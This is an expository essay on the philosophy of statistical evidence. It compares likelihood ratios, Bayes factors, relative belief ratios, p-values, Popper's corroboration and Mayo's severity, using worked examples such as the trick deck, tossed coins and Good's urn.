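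Likelihoods can involve judgement too. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* distinguishes statistical hypotheses from scientific ones. "The chance of heads is 1/2 and the tosses are independent" is a statistical hypothesis, whose meaning fixes the probability of any series of tosses. "The coin is evenly weighted" is a scientific hypothesis, and it fixes those probabilities only if we also assume something about how the coin is thrown. Most hypotheses that scientists care about are like the second. Their likelihoods are often beliefs that scientists share, which makes them less personal than priors but not different in kind.

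Hacking doubted whether the likelihood ratio is the right measure of support. Suppose enemy tanks carry serial numbers starting at 1, and an army captures one at random, number 2,176. The best-supported hypothesis is that the enemy has made exactly 2,176 tanks, because every larger total makes this serial number less probable. Its likelihood is about 1.4 times that of a total of 3,000. An ordinary physical measurement could favour one length over another by the same ratio, and Hacking saw no reason to call the support in the two cases exactly the same.

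It is the same in one respect. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio is the factor by which the evidence changes anyone's odds on h₁ against h₂, whatever those odds were. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle*, turn this into a test of which evidence is stronger. Everyone who is sure that either h₁ or h₂ is true, whatever their priors, will end up at least as confident of h₁ after learning e as after learning f if and only if e has at least as high a likelihood ratio as f. This is a good reason to measure support by the ratio if support means an effect on the odds between two hypotheses. Hacking may be uneasy about the tanks because a total of exactly 2,176 looks improbable beside all the larger totals taken together, which a ratio for two totals does not address.

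The likelihood principle, in the version Birnbaum used, is the separate claim that two results are equivalent as evidence if their likelihoods are in the same proportion for every hypothesis. Suppose one person tosses a coin ten times and gets two heads, while another tosses until the second head and needs ten tosses. If the chance of heads is θ, these results have probabilities of 45θ²(1 − θ)⁸ and 9θ²(1 − θ)⁸. The first is five times the second whatever the value of θ, so the principle implies that the two results are equivalent as evidence, even though the two people used different rules for when to stop. Birnbaum derived the principle from two assumptions, sufficiency and conditionality, which Evans (2024) states formally in *The Concept of Statistical Evidence*. Sufficiency is roughly the idea that a summary of the data is enough if it keeps everything relevant to the hypotheses, and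 conditionality is roughly the idea that experiments nobody performed are irrelevant. The principle does not determine which hypothesis the tosses favour, or by how much.

### The trick deck

Royall discussed a case that seems to count against his own view. Someone shuffles a deck of cards and turns over the top one, the ace of diamonds. The probability of this card was 1/52 if the deck is ordinary and 1 if it is a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds. The card therefore favours the trick deck by 52 to 1, well above the benchmark for strong evidence. Yet nobody would conclude from one card that the deck was a trick one.

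Any other card would have favoured a different trick deck just as strongly. If the top card is the four of clubs, it favours a deck of 52 fours of clubs over an ordinary deck by 52 to 1. Barnard made the general point in 1972 against Hacking, who had proposed rejecting a hypothesis if and only if some rival is much better supported. Barnard replied that there is always such a rival, namely "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did" (quoted in *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’*, 2015). The philosopher Deborah Mayo raises a similar objection in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014). Under the law, nobody has to name the rival in advance, so a researcher can look at the data and then construct a hypothesis that fits them perfectly.

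Royall accepted the likelihood ratio of 52 to 1 and denied that it was a problem. In his view, people resist the trick-deck hypothesis because they thought it very improbable before they saw the card, which is a fact about their beliefs, not about the evidence. Suppose one deck in a hundred is a trick deck, and the 52 kinds of trick deck are equally common. The last column gives the results if someone puts the card back, shuffles, and turns over the ace of diamonds again.

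| Hypothesis | Before any card | After one ace of diamonds | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deck | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| All aces of diamonds | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Some other trick deck | 0.0098 | 0 | 0 |

The first card multiplies the probability of the ace-of-diamonds deck by 52, which matches Royall's ratio. But it also rules out the other 51 kinds of trick deck, so the probability that the deck is a trick deck stays at 0.01.

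I think this explains most of the disagreement.

Royall's ratio of 52 to 1 is correct for the two hypotheses he compared. But someone who hears that the card is strong evidence for "a trick deck" will naturally think of trick decks in general, and one card is no evidence for that hypothesis. "Some trick deck" is a composite hypothesis, so its likelihood depends on how common the different kinds of trick deck are.

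Edwards offered likelihoodists another way to resist Barnard's tailor-made rival. His formulation of the law, which Steel quotes, applies only "within the framework of a statistical model". A model of a coin with a fixed chance of heads and independent tosses excludes the hypothesis that these tosses had to land in this order. But leaving a hypothesis out of the model has much the same effect as giving it a prior of zero, and somebody has to decide which hypotheses to leave out. The restriction also does not remove the trick deck, since such decks exist and are easy to describe in advance.

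### Support as a contrast

Fitelson argued in 2007 that the law of likelihood leads to the log-ratio measure, R. It seems natural to assume that e favours h₁ over h₂ exactly when e supports h₁ more than it supports h₂. Anyone who accepts both this assumption and the law has to rank hypotheses by P(e|h) on any given evidence. R ranks them this way, but D, L and Z do not. Likelihoodists would then face the objections to R.

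He also gave a counterexample in which someone draws a card from an ordinary pack and the evidence is that it is a spade. This evidence has a probability of 1 if the card is the ace of spades and 1/2 if the card is black. By the law, it favours "ace of spades" over "black". Yet it proves that the card is black, and leaves the ace of spades with a probability of only 1/13. Fitelson found it more plausible that evidence favours a hypothesis it proves over one it does not.

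Fitelson suggested that Bayesians could agree on the Weak Law of Likelihood in place of the law. The weak law applies only if e is also no more probable given not-h₁ than given not-h₂. (Mayo-Wilson and Saraf use the same name for the ordinary law without the claim about degree.) Fitelson's weak law does not apply to the spade, because a spade has a probability of 0.24 if the card is not the ace of spades and zero if the card is not black. Most measures of increase in firmness satisfy the weak law, but Festa and Cevolani constructed one that violates it. The weak law is a poor substitute for likelihoodists because P(e|not-h) is usually an average over several alternatives and depends on their priors.

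A likelihoodist can answer the counterexample as Tokhadze does, by applying the law only to rivals, meaning hypotheses that cannot both be true. "Ace of spades" and "black" are not rivals, because the ace of spades is black. This kind of conflict never arises between rivals, because if e proves h₂, it refutes h₁, so P(e|h₁) is zero.

That removes the conflict over proof but not the disagreement with other measures. If we replace "black" with "a black card other than the ace of spades", the two hypotheses become rivals.

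| Hypothesis | P(e\|h) | Prior | Posterior | R (decibans) | D | L (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace of spades | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 6.0 | 0.06 | 6.3 |
| Another black card | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 2.8 | 0.44 | 11.1 |

The law favours the ace of spades by about 2 to 1, as R does, while D and L both give more support to "another black card".

The problem goes away if we drop the assumption that favouring compares two separate amounts of support. On one contrastive account, which Jake Chandler discussed in 2013, we suppose that either h₁ or h₂ is true and ask whether e would then raise the probability of h₁. In the example, we suppose that the card is black. Learning that it is a spade then raises the probability of the ace of spades from 1/26 to 1/13 and lowers that of another black card from 25/26 to 12/13. "Another black card" scored so well on D and L because the evidence ruled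 out the red cards, which the supposition has already excluded.

*Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* proves that, for two simple rivals, this account always agrees with the law of likelihood, whatever the priors. Chandler compared four contrastive accounts and preferred the law to the alternatives. On this reading, the law does not commit anyone to R. Once we suppose that h₁ or h₂ is true, not-h₁ is equivalent to h₂, so Good's weight of evidence for h₁ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The difference between the R scores of h₁ and h₂ also equals this logarithm. Likelihoodists can therefore use the ratio without choosing between R and L.

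The drawback is that favouring no longer implies support in the ordinary sense. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* describes a white metal object, found near a tin mine, that burns with a bluish-white flame. In the example, cerium burns blue, cadmium red and tin bluish-white. The flame favours cerium over cadmium, but it is poor evidence for either, because the object is almost certainly tin.

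The philosopher Elliott Sober accepts that likelihoods without priors measure only how far evidence favours one hypothesis over another. He treats Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations of 1919 as favouring general relativity over Newton's theory. Each theory gave a definite prediction for the bending of light, but "General relativity is false" does not, because it covers every other possible theory, including ones that nobody has thought of. Sober's position is reasonable for a scientist choosing between two developed theories. But the lack of a definite prediction limits what we can measure, and it does not follow that support is always contrastive. In the disease test, where the only alternative to being ill is being healthy, the Bayes factor gives the support for a single hypothesis.

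### From evidence to belief

If likelihoods measure only how the data bear on hypotheses, it is fair to ask what use that measure has. The philosopher Greg Gandenberger has pressed this objection in most detail. In *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist* (2014), he offers a proof that no rule based purely on likelihoods meets minimal requirements for guiding our commitments to hypotheses. In *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, he concludes that likelihoods cannot guide belief or action without priors, and that likelihoodism is therefore not a viable alternative for reforming statistics.

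He argues against the idea that some likelihood ratio must be high enough to settle what to believe, at least between two hypotheses. Tokhadze gives a simplified version of the argument. A machine holds ten tickets, numbered 0 to 9, and on each run it selects some, all or none of them. It may be choosing at random, with a probability of 1/2 for each ticket, or it may always select the same set. On its first run it selects 0, 4, 6 and 8. This result had a probability of 1/1,024 if the machine chooses at random, and 1 if it was bound to select exactly those tickets. The ratio is therefore 1,024 in favour of "bound to select 0, 4, 6 and 8". But every possible first run would have favoured some such hypothesis by the same ratio, so it would be absurd to believe this one after a single run. Raising the threshold does not help, because a machine with enough tickets would produce a ratio above any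 fixed number.

Tokhadze replies that the threshold can vary from case to case. For this machine, it could lie between 1,024 and about a million. One run would then not be enough for us to believe that the machine was following a fixed rule, but if it selected the same four tickets again, the ratio would reach 1,024², or 1,048,576, and we could believe it.

This avoids the absurd conclusion, but the threshold looks very much like a prior. Suppose someone gives "random" a probability of 1/2 and divides the other 1/2 equally among the 1,024 possible fixed sets. The odds on any one set against "random" then start at 1 to 1,024. The first run brings the odds to even for the set it matches, and a second identical run brings them to 1,024 to 1. This person would use a threshold just above 1,024. In general, h₁ becomes more probable than h₂ when the likelihood ratio exceeds P(h₂)/P(h₁).

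Tokhadze accepts the connection and builds on it. We need only the ratio of their priors to conclude that h₁ is more probable than h₂. We can sometimes judge that two theories are about equally plausible without assigning a probability to either. He suggests basing such judgments on features such as simplicity, explanatory scope and predictive accuracy.

Tokhadze's example comes from brain scans of people considering whether to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. Most people would divert the trolley with a switch, but object to pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it. One hypothesis is that the footbridge provokes more emotion, and another is that people apply a single moral rule that gives different verdicts in the two cases. The scans showed more activity in regions associated with emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge. Tokhadze argues that this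 result is more probable on the emotional hypothesis than on the other, and that if the two were about equally plausible beforehand, the emotional hypothesis is now the more probable. Both could still be improbable, since some third explanation might be better than either. He concedes that the method fails where nobody can estimate the ratio of the priors objectively, as in the debate over whether God designed the constants of physics to permit life.

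So Tokhadze weakens Gandenberger's conclusion without overturning it. Comparing two hypotheses takes less prior information than working out the probability of either, but it still takes some. Where nobody can defend a prior with evidence, Sober advises reporting how the evidence bears on the hypotheses instead of asking what to believe. He points out that we could give theories objective priors if God had chosen the true ones by drawing balls from an urn with known contents, but nobody thinks they became true that way.

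Mayo-Wilson and Saraf prefer to combine likelihoods with a range of priors, an approach called robust Bayesian analysis. The likelihood ratio suits this approach because it shows how high a prior must be to reach a given conclusion. Eve's test has a ratio of 19, so people should now think she probably has the disease if they put its probability above 5% before the test, but not if they put it lower. Two doctors can agree on this 5% threshold even if they disagree about whether Eve has the disease.

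## What if a hypothesis does not fix the probability of the evidence?

Few hypotheses are as definite as "the chance of heads is exactly 0.7". "The coin is biased" leaves open how biased it is, so it does not fix the probability of 60 heads in 100 tosses. "The new drug works better than the old one" is composite in the same way. Even when h is simple, not-h is nearly always composite, because there are usually many ways for h to be false.

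To find P(e|not-h), we therefore have to average over the alternatives. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the rivals to h, and exactly one of them is true if h is false, then

P(e|not-h) = Σ P(e|hᵢ) × P(hᵢ)/P(not-h).

The weight of each rival, P(hᵢ)/P(not-h), is its share of the probability that h is false. The 9% false-positive rate in the disease test is an average of this kind, since some healthy women may have harmless conditions that make a positive result more likely. Researchers can count the proportions of healthy women that serve as weights in that average, but the weights for rival theories come from prior probabilities.

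### Priors inside the Bayes factor

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. If the coin is not fair, its chance of heads is either 0.6 or 0.75. The probability of this result is 0.0108 if the coin is fair, 0.0812 if the chance is 0.6 and 0.0004 if it is 0.75. The table shows how far the tosses support the hypothesis that the coin is fair under three sets of priors.

| Prior of "fair" | How the rest divides between 0.6 and 0.75 | L for "fair" (decibans) | R for "fair" (decibans) |
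|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 to 2 | −6.5 | −4.4 |
| 0.9 | 3 to 2 | −6.5 | −1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 4 | −1.8 | −1.0 |

Raising the prior of "fair" changes R but not L, while changing how the rest is divided between the rivals changes both. The only priors that affect L are the rivals' relative priors, but R depends on P(e), which depends on both those priors and P(h). *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) makes the same point about the Bayes factor for two composite hypotheses, which requires a prior within each hypothesis but not the prior odds between them.

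The priors among the rivals can even determine whether the evidence supports h. The next table compares "fair" with five different rivals, using the same 60 heads.

| Rival to "fair" | Probability of 60 heads | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads is 0.6 | 0.081 | 7.5 to 1 against fairness |
| Chance is spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.048 | 4.4 to 1 against fairness |
| Chance is spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.025 | 2.3 to 1 against fairness |
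| Chance is spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.0099 | 1.1 to 1 for fairness |
| Chance of heads is 0.75 | 0.0004 | 30 to 1 for fairness |

A rival hypothesis that spreads its probability evenly over all possible chances of heads makes every number of heads from 0 to 100 equally probable, at 1/101. Most of its probability goes to results far from 60, so it gives 60 heads a slightly lower probability than "fair" does.

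Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026) give a similar example in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, with five heads in five tosses. The result favours a double-headed coin over a fair one by 32 to 1. But it hardly favours the hypothesis that the person tossing the coin gives heads a slight advantage, with a chance of about 0.515, because that hypothesis makes almost the same predictions as the fair-coin hypothesis.

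With a coin, we can at least list the possible chances of heads. For the unknown alternatives to a scientific theory, we know neither the priors nor the likelihoods. Suppose one theory gives a result a probability of 0.8, its only known rival gives it 0.1, and each has a prior of 0.45. The remaining 0.1 belongs to unknown theories, which could give the result any probability from 0 to 1. The Bayes factor for the first theory is therefore between 3 and 9.8. If the unknown theories have half the prior probability and the two known theories share the rest equally, the range widens to between 1.1 and 24. The likelihood ratio between the two known theories is 8 in both cases, which is why Sober prefers to compare specific theories.

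### Rubin's objection and Good's answer

When Herman Rubin objected that P(e|h) is not well defined for a composite hypothesis, Good agreed that this was "certainly true in non-Bayesian statistics". But a Bayesian who assigns exact probabilities assumes that P(e|h) has an exact value. Good said he had taken this position for simplicity, to discuss the weight of evidence without going into the foundations of probability. His survey describes the simple likelihood ratio as "a very special case" of the Bayes factor, which is in general meaningful only to Bayesians.

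This answers Rubin only if someone can supply the priors. Rubin said there was "no conceivable way" he could state his own priors for one of Good's examples. He also thought that only a broad hypothesis can be true, and that a very specific one must be false, although it may be reasonable to act as if it were true. If he was right, we already know that most hypotheses with well-defined likelihoods are false.

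Rubin also reminded Good that adding weights of evidence is easy only if the pieces of evidence are independent given h and given not-h, which usually requires both hypotheses to be simple. Suppose the rival to "the coin is fair" spreads its probability evenly over all possible chances of heads. The first head then has a probability of 1/2 on either hypothesis, so its weight is zero. But under the rival it makes a bias towards heads more probable, so the second head has a probability of 2/3 and counts against fairness by 4 to 3. The weights still add up, but we have to calculate each toss's weight given the earlier tosses.

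### Comparing the best-fitting alternatives

One way to avoid these priors is to judge each composite hypothesis by its best-fitting member. Royall did not want to extend the law of likelihood to composite hypotheses in general, and suggested comparing selected pairs of values instead. Zhang (2009), in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, thought this left the original question unanswered and proposed two axioms:

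1. If every member of one hypothesis gives the data a higher likelihood than any member of another (by a clear margin), the data support the first hypothesis over the second.
2. If the data support a hypothesis over a rival, they also support anything it entails over that rival.

Suppose the best member of h₁ fits the data better than every member of h₂. By the first axiom, the data support that member over h₂. That member entails h₁, so by the second axiom the data also support h₁ over h₂. Zhang measures this support by the ratio of the two best likelihoods. This measure seems natural but does not follow from the axioms.

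In one of Zhang's examples, a new treatment succeeded in 9 of 17 patients, while the standard treatment was thought to work about 20% of the time. The best-fitting rate above 20% is 9/17, and the best-fitting rate up to 20% is 20% itself. The result is 91 times as probable under the first rate as under the second, which favours the new treatment being better. Averaging the probability of the result evenly over the rates on each side gives a ratio of about 270, so taking the best fit does not always exaggerate the evidence.

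Avoiding priors in this way causes several problems, one of which involves the trick deck. Drawing the ace of diamonds favours one kind of trick deck over an ordinary deck, so the second axiom implies that it also favours "some trick deck" over an ordinary deck. On Zhang's measure, that support is 52 to 1, even though one card is no evidence of trickery if all 52 kinds of trick deck are equally common.

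Another drawback, which Zhang acknowledges, is that in most cases no data can support an exact value over its negation, because other values arbitrarily close to it fit almost as well. If a coin lands heads in exactly 50 of 100 tosses, "fair" can only tie with "not fair". Averaging the probability of that result evenly over all possible chances of heads instead gives a ratio of 8 to 1 in favor of "fair".

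The best-fit ratio also makes it hard to combine evidence because, as *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* (2015) points out, these ratios do not multiply. If one person gets 60 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and another gets 40 in 100, each result counts against fairness by 7.5 to 1, and multiplying would give 56 to 1. But together they have 100 heads in 200 tosses, for which the ratio is 1. Multiplying fails because the two results fit different rivals, one with a chance of heads of 0.6 and the other with 0.4.

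Evans raises the more basic objection that the best-fit likelihood is generally not the probability of anything observed. In one of his examples, someone estimates how widely measurements vary around zero. If they treat future measurements as further unknowns and choose the best-fitting values for everything, the future measurements all come out as zero. Adding ten future measurements to ten real ones then halves the estimated variance without any new data.

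### Ranges of priors

Another approach is to extend robust Bayesian analysis to the priors among the rivals and report the resulting range of support. Good regarded interval probabilities, with upper and lower values, as more fundamental than exact ones. If the priors among the rivals are intervals, the weight of evidence is also an interval.

The range is useful only if we exclude some priors. If we allow any distribution over the coin's possible biases, 60 heads could count against fairness by up to 7.5 to 1 or for it by any amount. If we allow only distributions that are uniform over an interval centred on 1/2, the result lies between 1.1 to 1 for fairness and about 2.6 to 1 against it, however wide the interval is. People who accept this restriction can agree that the evidence is weak, even if they disagree about whether it favours fairness.

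Sometimes the priors of the rival hypotheses hardly matter, as in an example of Good's. An urn holds 100 balls, some black and some white, and the hypothesis is that exactly 50 are black. Someone draws a ball 90,000 times, replacing it each time, and gets 45,300 black balls. The rival that best fits this result is that 51 are black, but the result is about 400 times as probable if 50 are. Averaging over all the rivals cannot make the result more probable than the best-fitting one does, so the Bayes factor favours 50 by at least 400 to 1, whatever the rivals' priors.

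If we report a range, we give up the single number that Good, Carnap and Popper each wanted. We also cannot always say which of two pieces of evidence is stronger, because their ranges may overlap.

### Default priors

Harold Jeffreys and his successors wanted a number that did not depend on each scientist's opinion, so they proposed standard priors for common problems. One of these, the unit-information prior, carries about as much information as a single observation. Aust and colleagues describe an approximation that Jeffreys developed in the 1930s. With a unit-information prior, the Bayes factor in favor of an exact value is roughly the square root of the sample size divided by the best-fit ratio, if the estimate is close to that value. For the coin, this gives 10/7.5, or about 1.3 to 1 in favor of fairness.

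This is close to the 1.1 we get by spreading the rival's probability evenly over all chances. Jeffreys thought an error of up to a factor of 3 would seldom matter in practice, and by that standard the two priors agree. But taking 0.6 as the only rival gives a result that differs from both by more than a factor of 8, and someone may have good reason to consider that rival alone.

A default prior makes calculations comparable, but it need not represent anyone's beliefs, and it can mislead if it is too wide. Suppose a theory predicts an exact value, and a measurement differs from it by two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the measurement's random error). Suppose also that the rival hypothesis spreads its probability in a bell curve centred on the predicted value. If the curve's standard deviation is 10 standard errors, the measurement favours the theory by 1.4 to 1. At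 100 standard errors it favours the theory by 14 to 1, and at 1,000 by 135 to 1. This effect, known as the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox, arises because a wider curve puts more of the rival's probability on values far from the measurement. A scientist who chooses a very wide prior to express ignorance therefore ends up favouring the theory.

Evans recommends choosing a prior just wide enough to cover the plausible values, then checking how often the resulting evidence would be misleading. Suppose the alternative to a fair coin spreads its probability evenly over all possible chances of heads. Anything from 40 to 60 heads in 100 tosses then supports fairness. A fair coin falls outside this range only 3.5% of the time, but a coin whose chance of heads is 0.6 falls inside it 54% of the time. More data reduces both error rates, to about 1% and less than 0.1% with 1,000 tosses, whereas changing the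 prior would lower one and raise the other.

### Relative belief ratios and Bayes factors

Evans prefers to measure evidence by the relative belief ratio, P(h|e)/P(h), whose logarithm is R. Milne had defended R with general conditions on confirmation. *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength* (Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans, 2023) gives a detailed statistical argument for the ratio instead.

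They first argue that the relative belief ratio is simpler than the Bayes factor, which is the relative belief ratio for h divided by the one for not-h. The division has a purpose, since it removes P(h), but they see no point in comparing the two ratios because evidence for h is always evidence against not-h.

If every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally probable, "exactly 0.5" has a prior of zero and no prior odds. Statisticians who want a Bayes factor usually change the prior to give "exactly 0.5" a positive probability, as Jeffreys did for laws. Al-Labadi and colleagues object to changing a satisfactory prior just so that a formula can be used. They instead divide the posterior density (probability per unit of length) at 0.5 by the prior density there. After 60 heads this gives 1.1, the same as the Bayes factor with the changed prior. They prove that the two measures always agree if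 the changed prior is consistent with the original one. This agreement is a good reason to avoid the extra step, but it does not show that the Bayes factor gives a wrong answer.

They also argue that the relative belief ratio is less sensitive to the prior. When P(h) is 1/2, a small change in the priors among the rivals changes the logarithm of the Bayes factor more than that of the relative belief ratio. But the relative belief ratio cannot exceed 2 when P(h) is 1/2, so it can change little when the evidence is strong. The comparison also keeps P(h) fixed, and a change in P(h) affects the relative belief ratio but not the Bayes factor.

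A stronger objection is that, with some common priors, the Bayes factor can never give strong evidence against a hypothesis. This can happen when a scientist tests an exact value for an average without knowing how much the measurements vary. With two measurements and one ordinary prior, the factor against the hypothesis stays below about 5.2, however far the measurements' average is from the hypothesised value. The relative belief ratio based on the corresponding continuous prior falls to zero as that distance grows, as it should. Other priors also avoid the problem for the Bayes factor, so the problem is a reason to choose priors carefully as well as a point in favour of the relative belief ratio.

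Finally, Al-Labadi and colleagues deny that the size of either measure shows how strong the evidence is. Suppose a culprit left a trace of a trait shared by 1,000 people in a population of a million. If a randomly chosen person has the trait, the Bayes factor for guilt is about 1,000, which is "decisive" on a well-known scale of Jeffreys's, yet the probability of guilt is only 1 in 1,000. They conclude that the evidence is very weak, and that we should judge its strength by a posterior probability. Good would call the evidence strong and the prior very low. Al-Labadi and colleagues thus return to firmness as the measure of strength, although they still use the relative belief ratio to determine whether the evidence is favourable.

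The dispute continues, and *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) applies the relative belief ratio to a problem in particle physics. But Rubin's objection applies to this ratio as much as to the Bayes factor, because both require a prior over the alternatives.

### Is support any use once we have the priors?

If we need priors to calculate support, we may not need support at all. Someone who knows P(h) and P(h|e) already knows how probable h was before the evidence and how probable it is now. Brössel and Huber (2015), in *Bayesian Confirmation*, argue that support, which they call "a means with no end", then serves no further purpose.

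When NASA announces that data from a probe confirm that there is water on the Moon, people take the announcement as a reason to believe that there is. Brössel and Huber think the main purpose of confirmation is to guide belief in this way. But on the Bayesian definition, whether e confirms h depends on a person's degrees of belief, so we cannot then use confirmation to determine those degrees of belief.

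One reply is to base confirmation on some other probability function, such as Timothy Williamson's evidential probability or a similar function that Hawthorne proposed. Brössel and Huber answer that neither philosopher gives enough reason to think such a function exists. They do accept the initial degrees of belief a person has before any evidence, but those already determine what to believe as evidence comes in, without any measure of support.

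Brössel and Huber also consider using support to choose experiments. A scientist could calculate how much each possible result would support or undermine h, then average these amounts, weighted by the probability of each result. They agree this would be useful but say most Bayesian confirmation theorists have ruled it out. Those theorists want known evidence, such as Mercury's orbit, to support a theory, whereas the value of an experiment depends on what we might still learn.

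Bradley (2018), in *What Is Bayesian Confirmation for?*, replies that we often know that evidence supports a hypothesis without knowing anyone's exact degrees of belief. Suppose we know only that a physicist gave general relativity a probability of 0.5 in 1918 and saw Eddington's eclipse photographs in 1919. We cannot tell from this whether the physicist should have become more confident, but we can if we also learn that the photographs confirmed the theory given the physicist's beliefs. We can likewise tell that the members of a scientific community should have become more confident, even if they started with different priors, provided that each regarded the photographs as more probable if the theory was true.

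Bradley adds that support can be useful even when we know all the probabilities, because leaving out details can improve an explanation. A square peg's shape explains why it does not fit a round hole better than a list of the positions of its molecules would. Similarly, "the evidence confirmed the theory" may be a better explanation of why scientists became more confident than a list of their likelihoods. A theory of confirmation can cover both known experimental results and future ones. The problem of old evidence is a reason to extend the Bayesian definition, but we can still apply that definition to results we do not yet have.

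Support may also help us decide which theories to accept, which is not the same as deciding how confident to be in them. Huber, in *What Is the Point of Confirmation?*, had earlier shown that D equals a theory's expected informativeness:

P(h|e) × P(not-h) − P(not-h|e) × P(h) = P(h|e) − P(h).

On this view, when we accept h, we gain its content, P(not-h), if h is true and lose the content of its negation, P(h), if h is false. This gives D a purpose, but we still need both the prior and the posterior to calculate it.

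Bradley's reply works best when people agree on the likelihoods, as doctors can for the disease test. It is harder to apply to the coin, because people who disagree about which biases are plausible may disagree even about whether 60 heads support fairness or undermine it. They would have to compare their priors before making either claim.

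## Do significance tests, severity or e-values measure support without priors?

Scientists often avoid priors by using significance tests. A test starts from a null hypothesis, such as "the coin is fair", and a measure of how far the data depart from what the hypothesis predicts. The p-value is the probability of a departure at least as large as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. In 100 tosses, a fair coin has a 5.7% chance of landing heads at least 60 times or at most 40 times, so a result of 60 heads has a p-value of 0.057. In many fields, researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence against the null hypothesis.

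Good used his urn of 100 balls to show that such a result can strongly support the null hypothesis, which here is that exactly half the balls are black. Suppose that the number of black balls drawn is always two standard deviations above half the number of draws. The p-value is then 0.0455 for any number of draws, but the likelihoods change greatly as the number of draws changes.

| Draws | Black balls drawn | "50 are black" compared with "51 are black" |
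|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 1.5 to 1 against 50 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 7.4 to 1 against 50 |
| 40,000 | 20,200 | even |
| 90,000 | 45,300 | 400 to 1 for 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 501,000 | more than 10⁶⁹ to 1 for 50 |

Two standard deviations are ten percentage points with 100 draws but a third of a point with 90,000, and the nearest rival to "half" is a full point away. With 90,000 draws, "half" therefore fits the result far better than any rival, yet anyone using the 5% cut-off would reject it. Good suggested multiplying the p-value by √(N/100), where N is the number of draws, to make it comparable with a p-value from 100 draws. For 90,000 draws this gives 1.4, which is no reason to reject "half". He admitted that the example is less clear-cut if the chance of black can take any value, since a chance of about 0.503 would then fit slightly better than half.

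P-values also depend on the plan for collecting data. For the two people who each got two heads in ten tosses, the p-value for so few heads is 0.055 if the plan was to toss ten times and 0.020 if the plan was to stop at the second head. The two plans give proportional likelihoods, so p-values violate the likelihood principle.

Defenders of significance tests accept this because they want to control errors. Researchers who reject a null hypothesis only when the p-value is at most 0.05 will reject a true one at most 5% of the time, if they stick to their plan. Evans describes an investigator who narrowly misses the cut-off, collects more data and tests the whole set again. This is natural, but it gives the investigator a second chance to reject a true hypothesis, so the error rate rises above 5%. P-values used with a cut-off can control this error rate, but they do not measure support, because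 the same p-value can accompany evidence for or against the null hypothesis.

### Popper on statistical tests

In 1958, Popper applied his measure of corroboration to statistical hypotheses in *A Third Note on Degree of Corroboration or Confirmation*. Let h be the hypothesis that a coin's chance of heads is 1/2. The tester constructs a statement e that h makes almost certain but that was improbable beforehand, such as "the proportion of heads will be within δ of 1/2", and then tosses the coin to see whether e is true.

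Popper set P(e) at about 2δ, the width of the range. A narrow range makes e improbable beforehand, but e is then probable given h only if the sample is large. High corroboration therefore requires a close fit in a large sample.

Likelihood alone does not reflect how precise the evidence is. P(e|h) is 0.993 both for a million tosses with δ = 0.00135 and for 100 tosses with δ = 0.135, a range a hundred times as wide. Popper's E, which equals C when P(h) is zero, is 0.995 for the million tosses and about 0.57 for the hundred. (Popper printed 0.7606 for the hundred, apparently because he used δ instead of 2δ for P(e).) He concluded that C generalizes R. A. Fisher's likelihood, which is adequate by itself only when e is very precise.

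E also differs between results in Good's urn that have the same p-value. In both of Popper's cases, the range extends 2.7 standard deviations either side of 1/2. With such ranges, 60 black balls in 100 draws and 45,300 in 90,000 both make e true, but E is 0.57 for the smaller sample and 0.98 for the larger.

So Popper's measure expresses support and needs no positive prior for h. But setting P(e) at 2δ amounts to assuming that every possible number of heads is equally probable, which also follows from a uniform prior over the coin's chance of heads. Popper considered this assumption purely logical.

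He did not apply it consistently. He argued that a complete record of the tosses is useless as evidence, because h gives every sequence the same probability, so E would be zero even for a sequence of all heads. But E is zero only if P(e) also gives every sequence the same probability. If instead every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally probable beforehand, 100 heads in a row have a prior probability of 1/101 and a probability of less than one in 10³⁰ given h, so E is almost −1.

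Popper again required sincere tests, because "nothing is easier than to select statistical evidence" that favours a hypothesis.

### Severity

Deborah Mayo replaces the requirement that the tester be sincere with a requirement on the test itself. Mayo (2025) holds in *Severe Testing* that, for data to be evidence for a claim, they must agree with it and the test must have had a high probability of producing a worse fit if the claim were false. That probability is the severity with which the claim has passed.

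In Mayo's example, a plant discharges water that should be no hotter than about 150°F. The average of 100 measurements is 152°F, with a standard error of 1°F.

| Claim about the true average | Severity |
|---|---|
| Above 150°F | 0.98 |
| Above 151°F | 0.84 |
| Above 152°F | 0.50 |
| Above 153°F | 0.16 |

If the true average were exactly 151°F, the measured average would be 152°F or less 84% of the time. If the true average were lower, this would happen more often. So the severity of the claim "above 151°F" is at least 0.84 for every true average that would make the claim false. Severity doesn't need priors because it uses the least favourable alternative instead of averaging over all of them.

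Mayo stresses that severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. In this example the two are numerically equal, since someone who began with a uniform prior over all temperatures would now give "above 151°F" a probability of 0.84. Like firmness, severity rises as the claim gets weaker, reaching 0.999 for "above 149°F". This is odd for a measure that builds on Popper's corroboration, which he capped at the content of the hypothesis, so that weaker claims had a lower maximum.

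In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) object that Mayo's definition of severity does not require a hypothesis to make risky predictions. Mayo replies that a hypothesis is risky only in relation to a test, and that the test's error probabilities already measure this risk.

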